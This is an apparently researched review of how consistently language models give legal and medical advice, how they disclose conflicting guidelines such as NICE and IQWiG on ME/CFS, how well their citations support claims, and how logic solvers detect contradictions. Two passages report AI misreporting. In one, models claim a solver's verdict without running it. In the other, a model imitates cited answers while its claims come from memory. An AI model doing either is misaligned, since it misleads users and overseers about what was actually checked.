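Models can also give consistent legal advice that contradicts what other models say. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked models whether a company should break a contract when it has a more profitable offer and can fully compensate the other party. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time, and Gemini Pro 71.3%. A client who asked either GPT-5 or Claude again would almost always get the same advice, and might never learn that the other view exists.

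Engineers can also make a model more stable without improving its advice. In a test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. Software that performs the model's additions in a fixed order made all 1,000 identical but ran more slowly. That would help an investigator who needs to reproduce an answer. On the Colorado question, though, the model would name the same party as the winner every time, which would remove the only visible sign that it could have named the other.

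### Repeats with newer models

No published study seems to have rerun the 500 legal questions on current models. A rerun would have to guard against models remembering the rulings. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models the facts of 110 Supreme Court cases that had drawn a dissent. The models gave the Court's answer 91% of the time on average, which the researchers attribute mostly to recall. Recalling the outcome is useful to a lawyer, since the majority's ruling is the law, but it would make a model look stable on questions it couldn't settle from the arguments.

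The National Law Review describes the most comparable newer legal test, which repeated each task 1,000 times. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, was consistent only 57% of the time on complex legal tasks. To count as consistent, answers had to match in both reasoning and outcome, a stricter standard than naming the same winner.

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 107 real cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer that specialists at a Korean hospital had discussed together. The models answered each question four times, choosing among five options such as surgery or chemotherapy. Later answers differed from the first 12.8% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for the older GPT-4o. In a similar study of gynaecological cancers,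 *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, the model was fully consistent in only 37.2% of cases when researchers repeated them on the same day.

Other tests found much less variation. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will or let them go. They gave each dilemma ten times to each of 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, at temperature 1. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. A panel of 25 physicians was far more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of their votes.

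The difference may come from the cases. Chandak's team wrote theirs to contain everything needed to choose between two options, while the Korean summaries came from hospital records and allowed five options. Whatever the reason, a newer model may fail by answering as if a question were settled when doctors disagree about it. The explanations in Chandak's study usually mentioned values on both sides, such as the patient's wishes and the risk of harm. That is better than choosing without mentioning them, but it doesn't tell a patient that another doctor might well advise the opposite.

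Repeating a question word for word is a mild test of consistency, because even small changes in its format can reverse a model's interpretation of legal language, according to *Prompting from the bench* (2025). Answers may also change over time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rules rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same model name. A hospital or law firm that tested the model in March would have had no warning that its answers were about to change.

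Human experts aren't perfectly consistent either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that most judges made the same decision in 60% to 80% of pairs of similar cases. Some of the differing decisions may have been justified because the cases weren't identical, but no difference in the facts can justify a model changing its answer when it is given the same text again.

### Asking again, or asking another model

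Landon and colleagues suggest that doctors ask a model again or consult more than one, but asking again is a poor way to find out that experts disagree. In Chandak and colleagues' study, the variation in a model's answers had essentially no correlation with how divided the physicians were (−0.005 on average).

The legal results are similar. All three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 12 expected if instability were independent across models. A changed answer is a good reason to distrust that model on that question, but whether a model's answer changes is weak evidence of how hard the question is.

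Consulting different models works better, at least for exposing disagreement. A doctor who tried all six models in the Pennsylvania study would have seen a split in every case. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 60 ethical dilemmas three times each. Each model gave the same answer all three times in 85% to 100% of the cases, but the models disagreed with each other on 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. In 13 of those 27, the only model that differed from the rest was Llama-3-8B, which is small and dated. The models would still have disagreed on the other 14 without it.

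Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model graders. By a standard formula, those ten are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent graders. The errors of models that give medical or legal advice may be more or less correlated than these, but ten such models that agree are unlikely to provide as much evidence as ten independent opinions.

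Some systems put the same question to a model several times and report only the most common answer. In the Korean study, the models' first answers matched the specialists' decision in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases, and their most common answers in 66.3% to 74.5%. The benefit is uncertain because the second range leaves out ties, and recommending chemotherapy for everyone would have matched 72%. *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that patterns of instability in legal reasoning persisted after a majority vote. Voting also hides how divided the answers were, which matters most for unsettled questions, since an 11–9 split and a 20–0 result produce the same answer unless the system reports the count.

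A more promising use of repeated answers is to find out what the dispute is about. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system that does this. When several answers conflict, a model identifies the disputed points and turns them into new searches, and the system answers again using the documents it finds. This doesn't work if the first answers all agree, and the models in Chandak's study usually gave the same answer each time even when the physicians were split.

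## Recording which source said what: guidelines for chronic fatigue syndrome

Asking a model the same question many times is an unreliable way to find out that experts disagree. A developer can instead list known disagreements in advance and have the system check each question against the list. *ARCagent* describes a system that does this for myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). Such a list is only useful if it describes each authority's position correctly, which is difficult for this illness.

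### What NICE and IQWiG concluded

People with ME/CFS have severe exhaustion, unrefreshing sleep and trouble concentrating. The core symptom is post-exertional malaise, in which even mild activity can make their symptoms worse for days or weeks. No laboratory test or scan can confirm the diagnosis.

The dispute concerns two treatments. In graded exercise therapy, patients increase their physical activity in steps from a starting level they can manage. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a talking therapy that aims to change how patients think about and respond to the illness. NICE recommended both in 2007. In its 2021 guideline, NG206, it reversed its advice on graded exercise therapy and limited the role of CBT. Germany's IQWiG assessed both treatments for the country's health ministry and published its final report in 2023.

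| Treatment | NICE (2021) | IQWiG (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Graded exercise therapy | Do not offer it | The data don't allow a reliable weighing of benefit against harm |
| CBT | Offer it only to help people manage symptoms, function better and feel less distress | A hint of short- and medium-term benefit in mild to moderate illness |

"Dispute" overstates the disagreement between NICE and IQWiG. Both reject the idea that CBT is a cure. In *ME/CFS* (2023), IQWiG's press summary of the report, an IQWiG division head describes CBT as an option that can help patients "cope a little better with their situation". A "hint" is also IQWiG's weakest grade of certainty.

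IQWiG's draft of autumn 2022 found a hint of benefit from exercise. Patients and clinicians then described people who had deteriorated after exercise programmes, and IQWiG withdrew the finding. The trials didn't settle whether exercise was harmful. In PACE, a large British trial, 13 of 160 patients in the exercise group had a serious adverse event within a year, compared with 7 of 160 who had only specialist medical care. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there are also too few data to rule out harm.

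IQWiG and NICE also didn't use quite the same evidence. According to IQWiG's *Myalgische Enzephalomyelitis / Chronic Fatigue Syndrome (ME/CFS)* (2023), the full report in German, NICE had reviewed 85 randomised trials. IQWiG set aside 77 of them because it was unclear how many participants had post-exertional malaise, and so how many really had ME/CFS. It drew its conclusions about the two treatments from three trials, including PACE.

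NICE's review had found that graded exercise improved several outcomes, but its committee also considered patients' accounts of the treatment. Critics think the committee gave the trials too little weight. *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence* calls the new advice a U-turn. IQWiG notes that some committee members resigned a few weeks before publication.

IQWiG also doesn't write treatment guidelines, which in Germany is the job of the medical societies. It complains that many people who commented on its draft mistook its findings for recommendations. The societies' guideline on tiredness, from November 2022, tells doctors not to offer ME/CFS patients exercise based on the theory that they are merely out of condition. It allows behavioural therapy, particularly for accompanying symptoms. It largely follows NICE, so the guideline advice on exercise is much the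 same in Germany as in England. Some of the participating societies dissented, however, and IQWiG questioned such an absolute ban.

### A list of four known conflicts

Yuyan Chen's *ARCagent* divides ten sources on ME/CFS into 1,706 overlapping passages, which average about 155 words. More than half come from a 2015 report by the US Institute of Medicine, 214 from NICE's guideline and 58 from IQWiG's report. Each passage has a label with its source, section and topics.

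The labels also mark passages that belong to a known conflict. A plain text file, the conflict registry, lists four conflicts: graded exercise, CBT, the criteria for diagnosing ME/CFS and the name of the disease. For each one, it records each relevant guideline's position and a list of trigger phrases, including everyday ones such as "can I exercise with ME/CFS". When a guideline changes, someone with clinical knowledge can edit the file without retraining the model.

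Suppose a doctor asks, "Is graded exercise therapy still recommended for ME/CFS?" The system works through the question in five steps:

1. It finds a trigger phrase for the graded exercise conflict.
2. It classifies the question by topic, using 13 yes-or-no labels, and adds related search terms.
3. It ranks the passages by how well their words match the question, with extra points for the right topic. At most six go into the prompt, and no more than two from any source.
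4. It looks up the recorded position of each source it has found. NICE and IQWiG differ, so it adds a bonus to the conflict passages and tells the model that the sources disagree and that the answer must attribute both positions.
5. The language model, xAI's Grok-4.20, writes the answer and cites a source for each claim.

The published answer first states that major guidelines no longer recommend graded exercise, and cites NICE. After the words "Conflict detected", it adds that IQWiG reports low-certainty, short-term benefit for structured activity in some subgroups, based on a different appraisal of PACE.

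The answer names both bodies and gives a position for each, but the position it gives for IQWiG is misleading. IQWiG did find short-term advantages for sleep and general symptoms, but the answer leaves out its overall conclusion that nobody can yet weigh the benefits of graded exercise against the harms. IQWiG also found no usable data on subgroups in any of the three trials.

The design may have encouraged this error. The registry reduces each guideline's position to a broad direction so that a program can compare them, but "we cannot tell" isn't really a direction. Once the prompt presents the guidelines as conflicting, the model has to describe a conflict. The result resembles the nonexistent circuit splits that legal research tools have reported, although "don't offer it" and "the evidence is inconclusive" really do differ.

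Grok's answer without the system was arguably better. It said that major guidelines don't recommend graded exercise, and named NICE and the CDC. The paper criticises Grok for not mentioning NICE's ban, but the excerpt of Grok's answer printed in the paper plainly includes it. Grok did omit IQWiG, which matters less if IQWiG makes no recommendation.

The diagnostic criteria are a clearer case of source conflict. Another test question described a woman with five months of severe fatigue, unrefreshing sleep and post-exertional malaise, but no cognitive problems. The system reported that the sources disagree about whether diagnosis requires cognitive impairment, and that she hadn't reached the Institute of Medicine's six-month minimum. It advised reassessing her at six months. A doctor in England would also want to know that NICE's threshold is three months, though NICE does require cognitive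 difficulties. The paper's account of the answer doesn't mention the three-month threshold.

### When no trigger phrase matches

If a question matches no trigger phrase, the system pushes the conflict passages down the ranking, so that it doesn't bring up disputes nobody asked about. The score of a passage is:

score = word match + topic bonus + structure bonus + conflict adjustment

The conflict adjustment is +1.0 when the system detects a registered conflict and −2.0 when no trigger phrase matches. For example, a NICE passage on graded exercise might have a word match of 0.9 and a passage on general activity advice 0.5. Leaving out their other bonuses, which are equal, the NICE passage leads 1.9 to 0.5 when the system detects a conflict and trails −1.1 to 0.5 when no trigger phrase matches.

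This could be dangerous because the conflict label applies to NICE's passages on graded exercise as well as IQWiG's. A patient might write that a physiotherapist wants them to walk five minutes longer every week. If the trigger list doesn't cover that wording, the system ranks NICE's warning against this kind of programme lower. Chen reports no false alarms on unrelated questions, such as how to manage sleep, but doesn't report how often the triggers miss relevant questions.

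Step 4 has a similar weakness. The system compares only the sources it has retrieved, and if they agree, it reports a consensus to the model. If the search misses IQWiG's passages on CBT, for instance, the system could report a consensus despite a known conflict.

The registry also can't help with a conflict that nobody has entered. It avoids the false alarms of automatic contradiction scoring because a person decides what counts as a conflict, but that person has to read the sources closely. For example, the paper gives its highest severity rating to the conflict over CBT, where NICE and IQWiG nearly agree. It also argues that a system should hold superseded guidelines as well as current ones, but its ten sources include neither NICE's 2007 guideline nor the German guideline on tiredness.

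### The scores on conflict questions

Chen tested the system on 1,200 questions in eight categories, including conflicts between guidelines. Each question had a list of key points that a good answer should contain. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, checked each answer three times for each key point, and the majority result counted. The score is the average percentage of key points covered.

| System | Conflict questions, model grader | All questions, model grader | All questions, human raters |
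|---|---|---|---|
| ARCagent | 92.5 | 95.3 | 93.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4 | 89.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Grok-4.20 alone | 87.6 | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| ARCagent with ordinary retrieval | 86.2 | 89.3 | 89.5 |

The complete system did best on conflict questions, and ordinary retrieval did slightly worse than Grok with no documents. But the complete system's lead over Claude was only 2.1 points. The eight categories appear to be equal in size, since each overall score is the plain average of the category scores. That would mean there were 150 conflict questions, and the lead would be about three questions. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

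The registry probably isn't responsible for most of the gain over Grok either. If it were, the gain should be concentrated in the conflict questions, but the system scored 4.9 points higher than Grok on those and 4.2 points higher on average across all eight categories. It scored 6.3 points higher than ordinary retrieval on conflict questions and 6.0 points higher overall.

Chen also removed parts of the document collection to see which ones affected the score. Without any IQWiG passages, the conflict score fell only from 92.5 to 90.7. With no guidelines, just 18 passages on gene activity and patients' step counts, it was 88.5, still higher than Grok alone. So Grok can apparently cover most of the key points on a conflict question without being given either side's text, perhaps because it learned the guidelines in training. A high score therefore doesn't show that an answer disclosed the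 conflict correctly, and the paper doesn't report how often answers named both sides.

The human raters, however, scored Grok alone half a point higher than ARCagent. They were three medical graduate students, who rated 50 question-and-answer pairs for accuracy, caution, citation quality, usefulness and scope. ARCagent should have had an advantage on citation quality because it cites its sources. In defence of its model grader, the paper reports that the grader's average across all systems was within 0.2 points of the human average. But the grader scored ARCagent 1.7 points higher than the humans did and Grok 3.0 points lower, and these opposite errors partly cancel in the average. Together they account for all of ARCagent's lead over Grok in the grader's scores.

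Fifty pairs are too few to show that Grok is better, and the paper doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into percentages. Still, the system showed no advantage over the base model in the only check by other people. The same person built the system, wrote the registry and oversaw the questions and answer key, so the registry, though a sensible idea, still needs an independent test.

### Whether the source supports the sentence

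ARCagent's sentence about IQWiG cited a real report, and the link led to the right document. Several research teams have measured how often such citations support what the model wrote. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a program called SourceCheckup to do this, described in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They asked seven models 800 common medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

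*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. A language model writes the questions, and the model under test answers with web links. The program splits the answer into single medical statements, downloads the linked pages and checks each statement against them. It then calculates two measures:

- *Statement-level support* is the percentage of statements that at least one source in the same answer supports.
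- *Response-level support* is the percentage of answers in which every statement has such support.

The first measure is lenient, because a statement passes if any of the answer's sources supports it, even one attached to a different sentence. Even so, between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, weren't fully supported, and some contradicted their own sources. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. If its answers were of similar length, around 60% of the statements in those faulty answers would have been unsupported.

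A language model did the checking, but it seems to have been accurate enough for the task. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, which describes the earlier version, reports that the checker's judgments matched the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

Web search solves only part of the problem. In the earlier version, GPT-4 with search invented no web addresses, but nearly half of its answers still contained a claim that none of its sources supported. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found a similar pattern in commercial research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Their links can work and lead to relevant pages even when the facts in the text are wrong.

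These GPT models are old, and no published study seems to have repeated the SourceCheckup test on the current leading ones. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) applied a stricter version to small medical systems, using GPT-5.5 to judge whether the evidence cited for each claim was sufficient. It counted a claim as fabricated if it had no citation or if none of its citations supported it. By this definition, Gemma-2-9B with ordinary retrieval fabricated 18.8% of its claims and Llama-3.1-8B 20.5%.

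The highest rate, 31.8%, came from a system that was rewarded in training only for its final answer. The paper attributes this to the system learning to imitate the form of a cited answer, with numbered references in the right places, while filling in the claims from memory. A developer who, like Chen, requires a citation for every claim can therefore get citations without changing where the claims come from.

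One possible remedy is to make the model quote its source word for word, which *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests for clinical claims. A simple text search can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but not that it represents the document fairly. For example, IQWiG's report lists the advantages of graded exercise in one paragraph and explains in the next why they don't justify a conclusion. A model could accurately quote only the first paragraph.

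A source may also support a statement only in part. *MedCite* (2025), another test of medical citations, notes that this is common with real medical statements and argues that a score should capture it. ARCagent's sentence about IQWiG is an example. A checker that saw only the paragraph on advantages might well accept the sentence, but one that read the whole section should give it partial credit at most.

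### What a correct citation leaves out

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. SourceCheckup covers the first two. Conflicts between guidelines mostly involve the third, since an accurately quoted German assessment may be the wrong basis for care in an English clinic.

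Suppose a doctor asks whether CBT reduces fatigue in ME/CFS. One model's answer is that IQWiG found a hint of short- and medium-term benefit, with a link to the report. Another model's answer is that NICE advises offering CBT only to help people manage their symptoms, with a link to the guideline. Both answers would score 100% for statement-level and response-level support, and both are silent choices. A doctor who reads only one answer and follows its link will find that the source supports it, and will have no reason to look for the other source.

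Recording the source of each claim is still worthwhile, because it lets readers find mistakes. ARCagent's answer cites IQWiG's report, so a reader who doubts the claim about exercise can open the report and see that its conclusion is different. The record also has to include the version, because IQWiG's draft and final report share the project number N21-01, and only the draft found an overall hint of benefit from graded exercise.

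A test of whether an answer discloses conflicting guidance could combine the two methods in this section. For each guideline the answer cites, a program would search a registry for authorities that take a different position. It would then check whether the answer names those authorities and whether their documents support what the answer says about them. ARCagent's published answer on graded exercise would pass the first check but might fail the second.

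## Checking guidelines and precedents for contradictions with formal logic

The hand-built ME/CFS registry warns only about conflicts that someone has already entered. A logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, can look for conflicts that nobody has listed. A language model first translates each recommendation or legal rule into a condition and an action. The solver then compares the rules in pairs and reports every pair that could apply to the same patient or case but requires incompatible actions.

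A solver can't read a guideline, so a language model first translates the rules into symbols. The solver then reasons from them without the logical errors a language model can make, but its conclusions can still be wrong if the translation is wrong.

### One patient, two rules

The clash that Xie and Du found in twelve Chinese guidelines, between advice on kidney disease and advice on low blood pressure, shows how this works. Let *D* stand for type 2 diabetes, *K* for chronic kidney disease, *L* for symptomatic low blood pressure and *e* for the eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood (lower is worse). With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "if so, then", the two rules on SGLT2 inhibitors are:

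- Rule 1: *D* ∧ *K* ∧ (30 ≤ *e* ≤ 45) ⇒ recommend the drug
- Rule 2: *L* ⇒ contraindicate the drug

Call the two conditions *C*₁ and *C*₂. The solver checks three combinations:

1. *C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ is possible. An example is a patient with diabetes, kidney disease, an eGFR of 38 and symptomatic low blood pressure.
2. *C*₁ ∧ ¬*C*₂ is possible. The same patient with normal blood pressure would fit.
3. ¬*C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ is possible. Someone with low blood pressure and no diabetes would fit.

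The two groups of patients overlap, but neither contains the other. "Recommend" means the drug is allowed and "contraindicate" means it is prohibited. It can't be both for the same patient, so the rules conflict for every patient in both groups. If Rule 2 covered only patients with an eGFR above 60, no patient would fall under both rules, and they could never conflict.

Xie and Du sort conflicts into three types according to how the groups relate:

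| Type | Relation between the groups | Example | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | They overlap, but neither contains the other | The two rules above | 2,442 |
| Implication | One lies inside the other | Avoid metformin below an eGFR of 45; metformin is contraindicated below 30 | 115 |
| Intrinsic | They are identical | Continue, or stop, an SGLT2 inhibitor in dialysis patients | 37 |

The paper reports that local conflicts make up 90.6% of the total, but these counts give 2,442 out of 2,594, or 94.1%. If the total also includes the 73 pairs that only repeat each other's advice, the share is 91.6%, which doesn't match either. The discrepancy is small, and local conflicts are more than 90% of the total by any of these figures.

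The number of these pairs that would trouble a doctor matters more. Doctors normally understand a contraindication as an exception to any recommendation, so under the kidney and blood-pressure rules, many would hold the drug until the patient's blood pressure recovered. Xie and Du, however, describe these rules as a deadlock between long-term kidney protection and immediate safety. The metformin rules hardly conflict, since they just give firmer advice for sicker patients. The solver counts them as a conflict because a patient with an eGFR of 25 falls under both, and it treats "avoid" and "contraindicate" as different actions.

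### The pipeline against language models alone

The model DeepSeek-V3.1 translated each recommendation in three steps. It matched the drugs and diseases to standard medical codes, turned them into testable statements such as "eGFR below 45", and combined those statements into a condition. It also chose an action from a fixed list that included "recommend", "caution" and "stop".

Xie and Du then tested the whole pipeline on 226 pairs of rules, of which 97 conflicted, 69 were redundant and 60 were unrelated. They also gave the same task to four language models without a solver. The table shows each system's precision (the share of flagged pairs that really conflict), recall (the share of real conflicts that it flagged) and F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

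| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with solver | 0.826 | 0.898 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5 | 0.750 | 0.186 | 0.298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.224 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.750 | 0.093 | 0.165 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.727 | 0.082 | 0.148 |

GPT-5's scores imply that it flagged 24 pairs, 18 of them correctly, and missed 79 of the 97 conflicts. The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.1 alone and the pipeline, because the same model did the reading in both. The gap between them was much smaller for redundant pairs, where the pipeline's F1 was 0.729 and DeepSeek's was 0.616.

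The pipeline achieved this despite many translation errors. One of the paper's authors, who has training in medicine and data science, checked 565 translated rules and found 19.9% wrong. In more than half of the faulty rules, the model had lost context. A recommendation from a section on type 2 diabetes might no longer mention diabetes and would then apply to everyone. A rule that is too broad overlaps with more of the other rules and can create false conflicts, while an invented condition can hide a real conflict. Xie and Du corrected these errors before counting conflicts in the twelve guidelines, but they tested the pipeline without the corrections.

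The F1 of 0.861 is probably too optimistic for another reason. The answer key began as the pipeline's own output. Clinical experts corrected it, but they had no way to add conflicts between recommendations that the pipeline had never extracted, so recall doesn't count those misses.

Only 20 of the 226 test pairs were local conflicts, although these make up about 94% of the conflicts in the guidelines. The researchers kept all 37 intrinsic conflicts but only a small sample of the local ones. The result is therefore mostly about the rarer types, and 20 pairs are too few to measure performance on local conflicts precisely.

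Conflicts were also much more common in the test than they would be in practice. The 565 rules form about 159,000 possible pairs, and fewer than 2% of these conflict, compared with 43% of the pairs in the test. In practice, even a low rate of false alarms could produce more false conflicts than real ones.

### Direct questions about contradictions

The language models' low recall may be due more to the task than to a general inability to spot contradictions. A model that used "conflict" in its everyday sense would not flag the metformin rules and would lose a point. In a legal test with a more direct question, an older model instead reported contradictions that did not exist.

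*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) generated 50 documents for a fictional aerospace company and planted six types of contradiction in them: conflicting dates, numbers, issuing authorities, procedures and scope, and outright reversals of policy. For example, one document might require remote work and another forbid it. Human reviewers detected only 43% of the contradictions.

The team compared two automatic detectors: a small classifier trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, and GPT-4o, which read two sentences at a time and judged whether both could be true. A hybrid of the two used the more confident detector's answer when they disagreed.

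| Detector | F1 within one document | F1 across two documents |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 51.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 46.9% |
| Hybrid | 89.5% | 70.9% |

The published percentages imply that 51 of the 306 cross-document pairs were real contradictions. GPT-4o found 45 of them but raised 96 false alarms. The hybrid found 39, with only 20 false alarms.

These contradictions are more direct than Xie and Du's, which depend on which patients meet two sets of conditions. The detectors also helped choose the pairs, which probably inflates their measured recall. Still, GPT-4o missed few contradictions when asked about each pair directly, so a hospital or law firm without a solver might get useful results by asking a plain question and adding a second check. Conflicts between guidelines or precedents usually span documents, though, and even the hybrid performed much worse on those.

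### What the translation leaves out

Legal text is hard to put into logic because much of it depends on unstated assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on real non-disclosure agreements. The models had to decide whether a clause implied a statement, contradicted it or did neither.

When the models translated the text and a solver determined the answer, accuracy ranged from 42.1% to 74.5%. Answering "neither" every time would have scored 48%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate with the solver (74.5%) than when it answered the question directly (63.1%).

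One clause allowed the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer might conclude that the recipient can't use it for purposes not stated in the agreement. Strictly, this follows only if the agreement states the purpose, and a solver can't add that assumption. The researchers found 71 statements that the original dataset marked as implied but that didn't follow by strict logic. So if a solver finds no contradiction between two legal texts, the translation may have left out the assumption that would reveal one.

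Wang and colleagues also told the models to run the solver and report its verdict. All five sometimes reported a verdict without running it. Claude was more accurate this way, at 83.0%, but its answers could appear to have been checked by the solver when they hadn't been. A developer who wants that check has to run the solver in separate software and take the verdict from there.

### A conflict in the US tax code

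A faithful translation can still mislead if it covers only part of the law. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) examines a known flaw in the tax rules for selling a home. A married couple can exclude up to $500,000 of profit from tax if they meet certain tests, including that both spouses have lived in the home for two years. Otherwise, their limit is the sum of what each spouse could exclude alone, up to $250,000 each. A couple who have to move early, perhaps for a job, can exclude a proportion of the "applicable" limit, but the statute doesn't make clear which limit that is.

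Suppose the husband meets every test but the wife has lived in the house for only 12 of the required 24 months:

- With separate limits, they can exclude $250,000 + (12/24 × $250,000) = $375,000.
- With the joint limit, they can exclude 12/24 × $500,000 = $250,000.

If the wife has lived there for *m* months, the two readings differ by $250,000 × (1 − *m*/24). The difference disappears at 24 months, when both give $500,000.

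GPT-4o found the flaw with only one of three prompts, the one that quoted the ambiguous phrase. Adding the rules as computer code didn't change that. When the researchers ran corrected code in Prolog, a logic programming language, the program reported the conflict every time.

The first version of the code, written by GPT-4o, contained only one of the two readings, so it couldn't have found the conflict. The researchers fixed that and three other errors with GPT-5's help, by comparing the code with a model the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already built. A person had therefore noticed the ambiguity, and both readings were in the program before it ran. The program added only an exact account of which couples the ambiguity affects and by how much.

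A tax regulation has since settled the question in favour of separate limits, as the researchers mention in a footnote. A checker that contained only the statute would still report the conflict as unresolved and would mislead a taxpayer who relied on it.

### Checks inside legal systems

Some developers want the check to run whenever the system answers a question. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes building on Catala, a programming language for legislation in which each general rule carries a list of exceptions. An exception that applies replaces the general rule, but if two apply, the program returns a conflict error instead of choosing between them. Translating French family-benefit rules into Catala has exposed a bug in the government's software.

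In Heydari and Leowald's design, a language model drafts the legal analysis and a separate program accepts or rejects each step. For a filing deadline, the program could guarantee that the date follows from the rules as translated into formal logic. For a question such as whether a penalty is proportionate, it could check only that the argument covers every required step. To catch translation errors, a developer could have models translate a rule several times and use a solver to compare the versions. Heydari and Leowald cite work outside law that reached 99% soundness this way.

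*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes LexGuard, which adds a similar check to a system for criminal cases. One language model acts as prosecutor and another as defence lawyer, and each extracts facts and picks statutes from the same account of events. A solver then tests whether the statutes apply to those facts and whether the combined set is consistent, before a third component gives judgment.

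*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a related system for Chinese criminal law. Its solver first determines the charge and the relevant range of drug quantities. The system looks for similar past cases to help with the sentence only after that, which keeps a similar case from overriding the statute.

### Ranking precedents by court and date

Precedents are harder to encode than statutes because a judgment doesn't come as a condition and an action. One approach, which Di Florio and colleagues take from the philosopher John Horty, lists the facts that favoured each side. A new case must then come out the same way as an earlier one if it is at least as strong for the winning side. Their example concerns stolen trade secrets:

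| Case | Facts favouring the owner | Facts favouring the accused company | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took security measures | Product can be reverse-engineered; owner told outsiders | Owner |
| 2 | Took security measures; was deceived | Product can be reverse-engineered | Accused company |
| 3 | Took security measures; was deceived | Product can be reverse-engineered; owner told outsiders | Undecided |

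Case 3 is stronger for the owner than Case 1, because the accused company also used deception. But it is stronger for the accused company than Case 2, because the owner had told outsiders. The two precedents therefore require opposite results, and the facts alone can't settle the case.

Di Florio and colleagues therefore add the court and the date. In a longer example, the High Court of England and Wales has six relevant precedents that support different outcomes. Two come from county courts, which can't bind it. The Supreme Court has overruled a third, and a fourth was decided *per incuriam*, meaning that the court went against a binding precedent without the authority to do so. The remaining two still conflict, so the one from the higher court prevails.

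The exceptions can affect one another. A decision that seems to overrule a precedent does not do so if it was *per incuriam*, and the old precedent then binds again. A program has to trace the whole chain of decisions to determine which precedents bind. Even then, both outcomes remain open if two equally high courts reached opposite decisions at about the same time. The model is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test it on real judgments.

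The result also depends on which ranking rules the programmer chose. Dovier and colleagues, who encoded parts of Italy's criminal code, found two rulings on whether neck pain counts as an illness, which can decide whether an attacker is guilty of causing personal injury. Italy's highest court held in 2008 that it does, and a trial court in Bari held in 2022 that it is only pain. Their program gives equal weight to the first ruling's higher authority and the second's later date, so it reports a contradiction. Under Di Florio and colleagues' principle, court rank comes first, so the 2008 ruling would win. Neither program is wrong, because past judgments don't bind Italian courts as they bind English ones.

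### Falkor-IRAC

Bose (2026), in *Falkor-IRAC*, applies some of these ideas to Indian law. A language model reads each judgment and adds it to a graph, a database of cases, statutes and legal issues joined by labelled links such as "overrules", "conflicts with" and "resolved by". The graph recognises three types of conflict:

- *Coordinate bench:* two panels of the same number of judges reach opposite conclusions on the same provision. A larger panel can resolve the disagreement.
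- *Per incuriam:* a court relies on a precedent without noticing that another court has overruled it.
- *Distinguished:* a court sets a precedent aside because the facts differ, but on grounds so broad that it effectively contradicts the precedent.

A language model drafts an answer with citations, and a verifier looks up the citations in the graph. The verifier returns VALID if it finds the cases and no problem with them, INVALID if a case is missing, STALE if a cited statute is no longer in force, and CONFLICT if an unresolved conflict link joins two of the cited cases. If the result is INVALID or STALE, the model can revise its answer twice before the system abstains. If the result is CONFLICT, the user gets the answer with a low confidence rating and a warning that names the type of conflict.

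This is a promising way to get a system to disclose conflicts, but the verifier compares the cited cases only with one another. An answer that silently picks one side of a conflict and cites only that side can therefore pass as VALID. An earlier step searches the retrieved cases for conflicts, which may help. A safer verifier would check each cited case for conflict links to any other case in the graph.

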